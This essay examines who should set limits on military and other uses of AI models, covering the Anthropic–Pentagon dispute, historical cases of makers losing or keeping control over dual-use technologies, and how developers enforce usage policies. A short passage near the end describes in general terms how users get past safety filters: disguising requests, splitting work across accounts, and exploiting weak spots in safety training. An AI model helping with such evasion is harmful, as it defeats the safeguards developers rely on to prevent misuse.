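An elected government answers to voters, legislators and courts for how it fights, while a company that sells it software does not. If the company's terms rule out a lawful operation, voters can't remove the people who wrote them. Joel Thayer (2026) made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, after the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August. He wrote that Anthropic can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, called Anthropic's position "undemocratic". He said no company should impose policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed".

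This argument can persuade people who distrust the current government. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein says he distrusts it, but in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026) he points out that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 fighter and then choose its missions. He also imagines a president in 2029 whose AI supplier, Elon Musk's xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many people who sided with Anthropic would want that president to be free to drop xAI. If suppliers may limit what governments do, that includes suppliers whose values we dislike.

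The government's lawyers argued that AI makes the problem worse. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) describes a July hearing at which one of these lawyers compared a model with a rifle. An army can take a rifle apart and check it against the specification, but it can't inspect a model that way, and each new version might contain an undisclosed restriction. Anthropic's lawyer replied that this is true of every leading developer's models. That seems right, and it makes the difficulty of inspecting models a better reason to test all suppliers' models than to distrust a supplier that stated its limits openly.

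The Pentagon justifies its own policy more by the need for speed than by accountability. Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of a model that doesn't reliably do what people intend, though a commander who has to answer for mistakes might well disagree. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, thinks this could cover safeguards inside a model as well as contract terms. If so, the developer would lose both its right to object to a use and its power to stop it.

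### Declining a sale and vetoing an operation

Even if governments should decide how they use AI, a company can refuse to supply it. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Rozenshtein thinks the two principles are fairly compatible, since Anthropic can keep its limits, the Pentagon can find another supplier, and "neither side gets to conscript the other." Rita Lin, the judge in the California case, wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude," according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Hit With New Blow in Orwellian Court Battle*. The argument from democratic authority therefore supports changing suppliers, but punishing the old supplier or forcing it to sell needs further justification.

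Leigh Ann O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argues that a company that sells into the defence system and markets itself as indispensable can't then decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself. Her argument has some force once troops depend on a product, but it also means that a developer's freedom to refuse shrinks as its product succeeds. Tillipman cites a report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. A developer that expects such treatment has a strong reason to settle its conditions before the first delivery, or not to deliver at all.

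The word "veto" also obscures an important difference between a supplier that can switch off a model during an operation and one that states in advance what it won't permit. The first takes a decision away from the commander, while the second leaves the commander time to plan around the limit or buy something else. Anthropic could not switch off its models on the Pentagon's network. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the response of the appeals court that upheld one of the government's two actions against the company. The court said that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't rely on models that stay "trapped in amber". That is a reasonable worry about future versions, but the Pentagon can test each one before installing it.

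### Who decides what is lawful

The demand for "all lawful uses" is less modest than it sounds, because the buyer usually decides what the law allows. Tillipman explains that the government is the first to interpret "lawful", and often the only one to do so at the moment of use. Voters and judges can correct a bad interpretation later, but only if they learn of it, and much military use is secret.

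The buyer can sometimes change the rule as well. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is its own policy. On a Lawfare podcast in March, Rozenshtein suggested that OpenAI might sincerely believe the department's guidelines protect it, while the department is happy to agree because it can change them. OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, though the full text is unpublished. In June, the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the Pentagon would soon update the directive.

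Michael appeals to the laws Congress has passed, but Congress has passed very little on several of the disputed uses. When officials decide on those uses themselves, they can claim less democratic authority than when they carry out a statute, so his argument is weaker there.

### The case for statute over contract

Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write the rules. He objects to a defence secretary and a chief executive settling them by "bilateral haggling", with no public input and nothing to make the result last. He adds that if Anthropic holds firm, the government will get unrestricted AI from someone else, so only legislation can outlast a change of supplier or president. He wrote that in February, and by May the Pentagon had announced deals with eight other companies for "lawful operational use", according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*.

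Contracts are also poor tools for protecting the public. They bind only the parties that sign them. Tillipman explains that under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier in a dispute must usually keep working and seek money afterwards. Many military AI deals reportedly use more flexible agreements that give the supplier only the remedies it negotiated. Their wording can also leave gaps. After a public backlash, OpenAI added a term saying the Pentagon shall not "intentionally" use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, but Tillipman warns that this might not cover information about Americans that turns up during a broader task.

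A statute could bind every supplier and every agency. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy, tell companies what they must or must not build into them, and require public reports on how the military uses them.

### What existing law covers

American law already restricts surveillance. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a person's location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended this reasoning to shorter periods. But the government maintains that these rulings apply only when it compels a company to produce records, so agencies buy similar data without a warrant. Just Security cites a 2020 report that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than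 98 million downloads. The protest-tracking project described earlier could start with such a purchase.

The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate didn't take it up. Executive branch rules leave agencies a lot of discretion. A 2024 framework promises extra protection for sensitive purchased data but lets each agency decide whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 bans using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance of citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Read literally, that ban adds little to existing law.

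Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reports that Amodei replied to the Pentagon that some AI surveillance is legal "only because the law has not yet caught up". During the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 agents to monitor and infiltrate civil rights and anti-war groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. The work needed many people, which probably limited its scale. Just Security describes studies in which AI agents matched anonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles, and warns that an analyst could ask a model who in a dataset is likely to attend a protest. A law written when such searches took months may permit far more surveillance than lawmakers expected.

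There is less law on autonomous weapons. General rules on the use of force apply to them, including the duty under international law to distinguish civilians from fighters. But the Congressional Research Service finds no federal ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the law firm ECIJA's *Who sets the limits of artificial intelligence in the military sphere*. That leaves Directive 3000.09, which the blog Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* describes as too vague to impose a meaningful limit.

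Some members of Congress want to fill these gaps. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026) announced a bill to stop the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, and from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill with a framework for autonomous weapons that emphasises human judgement. But Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee also largely endorsed such weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

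Congress might well set looser limits than Anthropic did, and Rozenshtein accepts this. He thinks reasonable people disagree about how much automated surveillance is appropriate, and that autonomous weapons might reduce casualties in some situations. Anyone who supports legislation because it is legitimate has to accept that it may permit things they oppose. But until Congress acts, removing a supplier's limits may leave some uses with hardly any limits at all, so it is consistent to support a statute and keep contractual limits in the meantime.

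### The open-source objection

The open-source movement objects to restrictions on use regardless of who writes them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition, rejects licences that stop anyone from using a program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. In 2024 it applied the same principle to AI, saying that people must be free to use an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission. By this standard, a model whose licence includes a usage policy is not open source, even if anyone can download its weights.

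Richard Stallman, who founded the related free software movement, defends this freedom in *Why Programs Must Not Limit the Freedom to Run Them* (2012). He compares a general-purpose program to a pen and argues that pen makers shouldn't control what people write, even though someone may use a pen to write an order to torture a dissident. He also thinks restrictions would achieve little and could wreck the community that shares software. Programmers build new programs from many older ones, so if each author banned different uses, a new program would inherit more bans than anyone could keep track of.

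For AI, the main argument is about power. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that if only a few companies and governments hold the full models, they gain enormous power over everyone with limited or no access. Even a well-meaning developer may later change its policies or owners, or give in to a government. On this view, the Pentagon dispute shows the danger of letting a handful of firms hold technology that a state can seize or command.

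The comparison with a pen fails when the tool does most of a task itself, such as reading a million people's location records and picking out the protesters. The people in those records aren't the model's users, so letting users decide gives them no say. Open models also serve states, which can run them without a developer's consent. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists adapting "the best commercial and open-source technologies" among the aims of the June memorandum. Howard's argument is stronger where wide access helps people defend themselves, as with finding and fixing security flaws. It is weakest for Bostrom's black balls, technologies with which a few attackers could do more damage than everyone else could prevent.

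### Where the positions part

Some of this disagreement is about values. Evidence can't settle whether a general or a company founder ought to decide how an army uses a model. But the positions also depend on five questions that evidence can help to answer.

- **Have makers of powerful technologies ever kept control of their use?** If several did, and for long periods, the case for settling every condition before building is weaker. It also matters how they did it, since a maker that kept control only while it had no rivals offers little comfort to AI developers.
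- **Can developers see misuse and stop it?** Building first and governing later depends on this, unless the downstream defences that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer can do most of the work.
- **Do a developer's terms survive a powerful buyer?** Thayer thinks they should give way once the military depends on the product. Rozenshtein thinks they hardly matter, because the buyer can go elsewhere. Amodei's race to the top needs them to hold.
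- **How fast do substitutes arrive?** A developer's restraint and its usage policy both lose force once rivals catch up. Open-source advocates welcome quick substitutes for that reason, because they make it harder for any one company to control access.
- **Which rules do authorities enforce?** The Statement on Superintelligence needs enforceable limits on capability. Rozenshtein's proposal depends largely on limits on use, including uses that the government may want to keep secret.

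## What became of makers' control over earlier dual-use technologies

Since 1945, physicists, reactor builders, a programmer, drug companies, a spyware firm and a satellite operator have each made something powerful that others used in ways the makers had not chosen. Some makers lost any say almost at once, while others kept some influence, usually because the users still needed something from them. The drug companies even gained influence, decades after prisons began using their products in executions.

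### The atomic scientists

The physicist Leo Szilard helped start the American atomic bomb project because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. In 1939 he wrote a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, urging the US government to begin work. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the bomb was ready, and some of the project's scientists began to argue against a surprise attack on Japan.

On 11 June 1945, seven Manhattan Project scientists, including Szilard, proposed demonstrating the atomic bomb to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, *The Franck Report*, 1945). They warned that a surprise attack would destroy the trust that international control required, and that other countries might overcome the American lead in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

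James Franck took the report to Washington to give it to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), and nobody is sure that Stimson ever read it. However, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) describes a memorandum of 26 June in which an assistant summarised the report's main arguments for him. By then the committee advising Stimson had twice recommended using the bomb, and four senior scientists had rejected a demonstration. The four wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" and that "as scientific men" they had "no proprietary rights" over such questions.

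Szilard tried again on 17 July with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), in which he and 69 colleagues asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that the petition go through official channels and did not forward it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, found two later lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the dates their jobs ended. He infers that officials used the lists to punish them.

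These scientists knew roughly what the army planned but could not stop it, and the army did not need their consent to use a finished bomb. Secrecy law kept them from appealing to the public. A fair hearing might not have helped, since Groves had written in April that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

Szilard is more comparable to an AI developer's staff than to the developer itself. The US government owned the bomb project, whereas an AI company owns its models and can turn a customer away. If a government forced a developer to supply a model, as Hegseth suggested the Defense Production Act would allow, the company's position would be closer to Szilard's.

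### Canada's reactor in India

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, which produced plutonium as it ran. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement gave Canada no way to check. Canada tried to add safeguards when it negotiated the fuel supply. In 1960 a Canadian diplomat showed the resulting secret terms to US officials. The *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records that India would inspect itself and count its own fuel rods once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but only of plutonium from Canadian fuel, which nobody could tell apart from plutonium made with Indian fuel.

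The American official replied that the Canadians had no safeguards. The diplomat privately agreed that the terms were bad and explained that Canada had become too "enmeshed" in the project to insist on better ones. Canada also feared that India would finish the reactor alone, with its own fuel, and that a failure would embarrass it.

Around 1970 India stopped releasing statistics on its plutonium production. Pierre Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, warned Indira Gandhi in October 1971 that using the plutonium in an explosive would make Canada reconsider its help. She called the concern "hypothetical", according to a history by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. India said it had kept its promise, because the explosion was peaceful and the fuel was not Canadian. The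 Carnegie Endowment (2006) reports that India has since admitted it was testing a weapon design.

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation at once and formally ended it in 1976. By then India could build reactors of the Canadian design without help, and it later built four more. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) adds that the Soviet Union supplied the fuel and equipment Canada withheld. CIRUS ran until 2010, the year Canada agreed to resume nuclear trade with India. Canada's leverage may be shrinking again. Reevely (2026) reports in *India wants to buy less Canadian uranium. Canada's nuclear lab is helping* that India wants to buy less Canadian uranium, and that the American consortium that runs Canada's national nuclear laboratory is helping to develop a fuel that would let India do so.

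In response to India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and in 1975 agreed on a list of exports that would require international inspection. The rules were voluntary, and the group granted India an exception in 2008. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) quotes a US official's judgement that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop countries from developing weapons on their own. The guidelines also did not cover reactors that customers already had.

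Canada's position after supplying the CIRUS reactor to India closely resembles that of a developer whose AI model is installed on a customer's closed network. Canada had a promise about use, depended on India to report on itself, and could threaten only to withhold future supplies. Anthropic is in much the same position with its models on the Pentagon's network, though a model probably loses its value faster than a reactor. Canada's best chance to demand inspections was in 1956, before it had committed its money and reputation, which supports settling conditions early.

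### PGP

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted messages so well that governments could not easily read them. He rushed the release because the US Senate was considering a bill that might have led to a ban on encryption the government could not break. Others posted the program online, and it soon spread abroad.

American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. In 1993 customs officials began investigating Phil Zimmermann, who had written the encryption program PGP. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. The export rules didn't cover printed books, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version of PGP and rebuilt the program from it.

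The US government moved commercial encryption off its list of weapons in late 1996. In January 2000 it let companies export most retail encryption products, whatever their strength, after a single technical review. PGP was only one reason for these changes. Foreign firms were selling encryption that American firms could not, online shopping needed strong encryption, and courts had begun to treat computer code as protected speech.

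In this case the government lost control, while Zimmermann had given up his own on purpose. He could not see who used PGP or withdraw it from anyone. Both human rights groups and criminals used it. After the attacks of September 2001, he said he did not regret releasing it.

A developer that publishes its model's weights is in Zimmermann's position, and the government's failure suggests that prosecuting the developer afterwards would not recover the copies. But PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, while the largest AI models need expensive hardware. This gives governments another point of control and is one reason for export controls on AI chips. PGP also mainly protected the people who used it, so its spread is weak evidence about how much harm a widely copied AI model would do.

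### Drugs for executions

For about three decades, American prisons executed people with ordinary medicines, and the manufacturers had little say in this until 2011. That January, Hospira, the only American supplier of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped making it. The company had planned to produce the drug in Italy, but Italy wanted a guarantee that none would be used in executions. States switched to pentobarbital. In July, its Danish maker, Lundbeck, began checking every American order. It refused to supply prisons in states that carried out executions and made other buyers promise not to resell the drug. The European Union added export controls in December.

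These restrictions caused shortages that also affected patients, because American anaesthetists lost access to sodium thiopental too. In 2013 Missouri planned to execute a prisoner with propofol, an anaesthetic that hospitals rely on every day, and had obtained some from a wholesaler against the manufacturer's terms. The governor called off the execution after warnings that Europe might restrict exports of the drug to the whole United States. By 2016, when Pfizer adopted similar controls, more than 20 companies had done so.

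States looked for substitutes. Some paid compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, to make pentobarbital. Others used midazolam, a sedative. In 2014 an Arizona prisoner took nearly two hours to die after receiving it with another drug. The Supreme Court allowed the use of midazolam in executions the next year in *Glossip v. Gross*. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025.

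Many states also passed laws hiding who supplied the drugs. Georgia's 2013 law made the supplier's identity a "confidential state secret". A manufacturer that doesn't know who sold its drug to a prison can't easily stop further sales. Some companies that found out went to court, with mixed results. In 2017 a distributor sued Arkansas, saying the state had misled it to get a drug, but the executions went ahead. In 2018 the drug maker Alvogen persuaded a Nevada judge to stop the state from using its midazolam, and Nevada did not carry out the execution.

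American executions fell from 43 in 2011 to 20 in 2016, then rose to more than 40 in 2025. Shortages of lethal-injection drugs contributed to the fall, though juries were also imposing fewer death sentences. The drug companies delayed executions and made them harder to arrange, but determined states found other methods.

A prison that wants another dose of an execution drug has to buy it, much as a user of a hosted model has to send another request. Distributors make it harder for drug makers to control who gets their products, as cloud resellers do for AI developers. But drug makers lost little revenue by refusing prisons, because executions used tiny amounts of their products, and refusing also spared them terrible publicity. An AI developer that refuses an army can lose a large customer, so AI developers will probably be less willing to refuse.

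### Pegasus

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, which can secretly take over a phone and read its messages. NSO sells it only to governments, under contracts that limit its use to fighting serious crime and terrorism. In 2021 journalists and Amnesty International published evidence that customers had used it against reporters, activists and politicians. That year a London court found that agents of Dubai's ruler had used Pegasus to hack the phones of his former wife and her lawyers.

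NSO could cut off customers, and sometimes did. An adviser to NSO warned one of the lawyers, and the company ended the contract. Court filings made public in 2024 showed that it had disconnected ten customers for abuse. NSO has said that it doesn't monitor whom its customers target and checks their records only when someone complains, so it often learned of misuse from outsiders. It also depended for its income on the customers it was supposed to police.

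The New York Times reported in 2021 that NSO cancelled its Saudi contract after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and that the Israeli government, which licenses NSO's exports, then encouraged the company to keep working with Saudi Arabia.

The strongest resistance came from WhatsApp, whose servers NSO had used in 2019 to target about 1,400 people. WhatsApp noticed the attack, closed the hole and sued. It won in December 2024, and a jury awarded $167.3 million in punitive damages the following May. Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut that sum to $4 million in October 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. Scroll.in's *US court bans NSO Group from using spyware to target WhatsApp users* reports that she limited punitive damages to nine times the compensatory damages because courts had seen too few such cases to call NSO's conduct "particularly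 egregious".

Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. That order may matter more than the money, since NSO had told the court that such an order could force it to close (Dissent, *Judge bars NSO from targeting WhatsApp users with spyware*, 2025). But the order came six years after WhatsApp sued, and Hamilton found "no dispute that the conduct is ongoing" (Al Jazeera, *US court bars Israeli spyware firm from targeting WhatsApp users*, 2025). NSO has appealed and was still filing arguments in August 2026 (MLex, *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation*, 2026). Other spyware makers can sell to the same governments.

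Of the six technologies, Pegasus is the most like AI sold to security agencies, because it is software, its customers work in secret, and its rules are set by contract. NSO's record suggests that the ability to disconnect customers achieves little if the supplier chooses not to check what they are doing. Most AI developers have better reasons to check than NSO did, because surveillance is a small part of their business. WhatsApp's success also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for defences outside the product, since WhatsApp found the misuse and had a strong reason to fight it because its own servers were under attack.

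### Starlink

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, switched on its Starlink satellite internet service in Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022. That September, Ukraine asked for coverage near Russian-held Crimea so it could attack the Russian fleet with drone boats, and Musk refused. In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said the company had never meant Starlink to be a weapon and had taken steps to limit its use for controlling drones.

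The first refusal worked because a drone boat could not be steered to its target without a connection. The wider limit was less effective. Ukraine continued to direct drones over Starlink (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), and SpaceX later worked with Ukraine to protect its access.

Russia's use of Starlink was harder for SpaceX to control. SpaceX doesn't sell Starlink there, but reports emerged in 2024 that Russian troops were using terminals that middlemen had bought in other countries. A Russian attack drone carried one as early as September 2024, according to Militarnyi's *Defense Ministry Adviser*, though putting terminals on drones became common only at the end of 2025. SpaceX could not simply turn off the service at the front, because Ukraine was using it there too. Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* reports that Ukraine had about 30,000 Starlink systems.

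In late January 2026, SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry agreed that Ukraine would list the terminals its own people used and SpaceX would disconnect the rest. Civilians could register at a local government office and soldiers through a secure military system, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Tracking Starlink Terminals to Disable Those Used by Russian Forces*. SpaceX had already begun emergency measures, and on 1 February Musk said that they seemed to have worked. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* judged that the block was already weakening Russian attacks on Ukrainian supply lines. Much of the evidence about the block's effects comes from Ukrainian officials and soldiers, who have reason to stress its success, but there is little doubt that Russia lost a service it had come to depend on.

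Starlink resembles a hosted AI model. SpaceX could see where a terminal was but not who was holding it, just as a developer can read a request without knowing its purpose. SpaceX solved this with help from a customer that knew which users were genuine. AI developers could do the same for sensitive uses by asking a trusted body to vouch for users, though this would not restrain the trusted body itself.

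Russia had no equally good satellite network to switch to, whereas someone who loses access to one AI model can often switch to another the same day. Musk's refusal over Crimea also shows why Rozenshtein and others worry about suppliers with this much power, because one businessman decided whether an attack in someone else's war could go ahead.

### Who kept a say

The table puts each case through the four questions.

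| Case | Could the maker see the use? | Could it stop the use? | Could the user go elsewhere? | Could a government compel the maker? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists, 1945 | Yes, if they knew the plans | No | The army already had the bombs | Yes, it employed them and enforced secrecy | The US bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 |
| CIRUS, 1956–1976 | Barely, since India inspected itself | No, Canada could only withhold later supplies | Yes, to its own fuel and Soviet help | Canada's government was itself the supplier | India tested a device in 1974 |
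| PGP, 1991–2000 | No | No | Anyone could copy PGP freely | Prosecutors could charge Zimmermann but not recall copies | The US loosened its export rules |
| Execution drugs, from 2011 | Partly, and less after the secrecy laws | Partly, by refusing new orders | Yes, but slowly | States did not force them to sell, and Europe backed their refusal | Executions fell, then rose again |
| Pegasus, from 2019 | Usually only after a complaint | Yes, by disconnecting a customer | Yes, to other spyware | Israel controlled its exports | NSO cut off some customers, but misuse continued |
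| Starlink, 2022–2026 | It saw locations but not users | Yes, once it could tell users apart | Not quickly | The US had influence as a customer and regulator | Russian troops lost access in February 2026 |

The drug companies, NSO and SpaceX had the most leverage, and in each case the user needed a continuing supply. Prisons needed new doses, Pegasus customers needed NSO's support, and soldiers needed the satellites. This dependence gives a maker much less power when users have alternatives, as India did for its fuel supply. The drug companies' influence weakened as states found other methods, and SpaceX's would probably weaken if a rival built a comparable network.

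Makers did not always use the control they had. NSO could disconnect customers but had a financial reason to keep them. SpaceX took more than a year to cut off Russian troops after the first reports that they were using its service, partly because it could not tell them from Ukrainians. The drug companies, which had the least to lose, acted most firmly.

Control did not always decline once the technology existed. Canada had its best chance to set terms at the start, which fits the erosion argument. But the drug companies gained influence decades after their products were first used in executions, and SpaceX had more control over Russian use in 2026 than in 2024. Both SpaceX and the drug companies could tighten control late because they were still supplying the product. A developer that keeps hosting its own models may be able to do the same.

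### The cases that nobody remembers

Six well-known cases can't show how often makers lose control. Historians and journalists write about nuclear tests and spyware scandals, but when a company quietly declines a sale, there is usually no event for them to cover. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. People remember his departure largely because he later won the Nobel Peace Prize. Others may have declined to join the project without leaving any record.

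Australia, which has the world's largest known uranium resources, agreed in 2014 to sell some to India, but worries about weapons held up exports until the two governments signed a further deal in July 2026 (Graham-McLay, 2026, *Australia agrees to sell uranium to India, ending a long stalemate*). Australia kept control of its own uranium for those 12 years, but it did not stop India from having nuclear weapons or buying uranium from other countries.

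If makers often refuse sales quietly, the famous cases make their control look weaker than it is. But some losses of control are hidden too. Nobody knows how many people governments have spied on with Pegasus, and secrecy laws hide which companies' drugs prisons have used in executions. Suppliers may also exaggerate how often they turn down customers, since outsiders can rarely check. It is hard to say whether the available evidence understates or overstates makers' control overall.

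In 1969 Canada sold Taiwan a research reactor much like India's CIRUS, and Taiwan, like India, promised not to use it for military purposes. By 1974 Taiwan had secretly built a small plant for extracting plutonium. According to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, the United States made Taiwan dismantle the plant by threatening to withdraw all military aid. Unlike India, Taiwan relied on the United States for its defence. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that the user's dependence mattered more than the wording of the promise. The dependence doesn't have to be on the maker, since the United States, not Canada, forced Taiwan to stop.

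## How use policies are enforced on models the developer hosts

Like Starlink's users, users of a hosted AI model depend on continued access to a service, so the developer can cut them off. But the developer has to notice a forbidden use and be willing to act on it.

### From a written rule to a ban

The wording of a usage policy affects how easily a developer can enforce it. All 30 policies that Klyman studied forbid illegal content. This broad ban is hard to automate because software can't easily determine which country's law applies or what the user will do with the answer. Narrower rules are easier to apply, but each needs its own filter. A filter for praise of violence needs different training examples from a filter for malware, and Klyman warns that developers have few examples of the uses that fewer policies forbid.

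Developers mostly use software for the first check on whether a use breaks their policies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) quotes OpenAI's account of how this worked for GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. Classifiers and hand-written rules flagged content that might break the policy. Human reviewers checked that the classifiers were blocking the right things and studied how people were using the models. OpenAI also investigated unusual traffic from other companies' software to learn about new kinds of abuse. A user who kept sending forbidden requests could get a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban.

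Some enforcement cases start with a complaint from a user. For its services in Europe, Anthropic uses these reports alongside its own detection, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

As a last step, users can appeal a ban. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells them to log in to the banned account and fill in a form so that staff can look into the case. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals. This process corrects mistakes only for people who use it. An honest customer who has lost years of saved work will probably appeal, while a scammer with 50 disposable accounts can open another account instead.

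Strict enforcement can also block useful work that technically violates a policy. Klyman's examples include charities that advise drug users on reducing the danger, which may break rules on illegal drugs. Researchers who test a model's safeguards risk losing their accounts too, because none of the seven major developers in an earlier study fully exempted them.

Determined users can get past the filters by disguising what they want, spreading the work over several accounts or phrasing requests in ways that a model's safety training handles badly. Klyman concludes that even developers who host their models probably cannot enforce their policies in many cases.

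### Where the developer loses sight of the user

Many people use models through a cloud company. In 2024 Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, including Amazon itself. Klyman compared their policies restriction by restriction, counting two policies as agreeing on a restriction if both included it or both left it out. Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on less than 60% of the restrictions. Amazon would have needed different filters for different models to enforce every developer's rules, and Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies did this.

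A business that builds an app on a model may send all its users' requests through one account. The developer then sees one customer instead of thousands of people, and closing the account over one person's misuse would cut off everyone. Wan and colleagues report that IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, lack information about how much people use their models in other companies' products and for what purposes.

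Some business customers negotiate terms under which the developer does not keep their prompts and answers. A classifier can still block a dangerous exchange as it happens, but the developer can't later notice that many harmless-looking requests belonged to one harmful project. Reviewing requests together in this way is the most likely way to catch a careful user. On a closed network such as the Pentagon's, Anthropic can't see the requests at all.

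These blind spots mostly involve large organisations, which also hold the most data about other people. A developer can monitor a student using the public service more closely than it can monitor an army or an insurer.

### What developers disclose about enforcement

Klyman's study describes the usage policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. Of these developers, 18 kept the weights of their main models closed and 19 were American. Anthropic had the longest policy, with 69 forbidden uses, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had the shortest, with 6. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, child abuse material in 21 and weapons in only 7.

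Klyman suggests that some developers were responding more to political and reputational risk than to the severity of the harm. The ranking is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because every policy also banned illegal content, which includes child abuse material. Some of the rules weren't really the developers' own choice. The Chinese companies Baidu and DeepSeek, for example, banned content "subverting state power", a phrase from Chinese regulations.

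Developers disclosed much less about enforcement. Of the fourteen that had filled in a detailed questionnaire about their practices earlier that year, ten described in general terms how they enforced their policies, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a reason for enforcement actions. Google said it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

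The questionnaire came from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public. The average score fell from 58 to 41, partly because the test was harder, with 55 new questions and stricter versions of some others. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

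Five of the questions concerned usage policies. Every company earned the two points for stating who may use its model and for what. Anthropic earned all five points, OpenAI three and Meta only those two, which means Meta did not adequately disclose how it enforced its policy, how often it did so or whether the rules differed between regions.

OpenAI became less open about how it enforces its policies between the releases of GPT-4 and o3. It gave an account of the process for GPT-4, but in the o3 documentation it only briefly notes that the model can refuse to make an image if a request may break the rules. OpenAI's separate reports on misuse contain far more detail, but the company chooses which cases to include.

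### What the published numbers can and can't show

Anthropic publishes the most complete figures. It banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, according to its *Platform Security* (2025), and 690,000 in the following six months. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The increase may have come from more abusive users, better detection or a wave of automatically created accounts, but the published figures don't distinguish between these.

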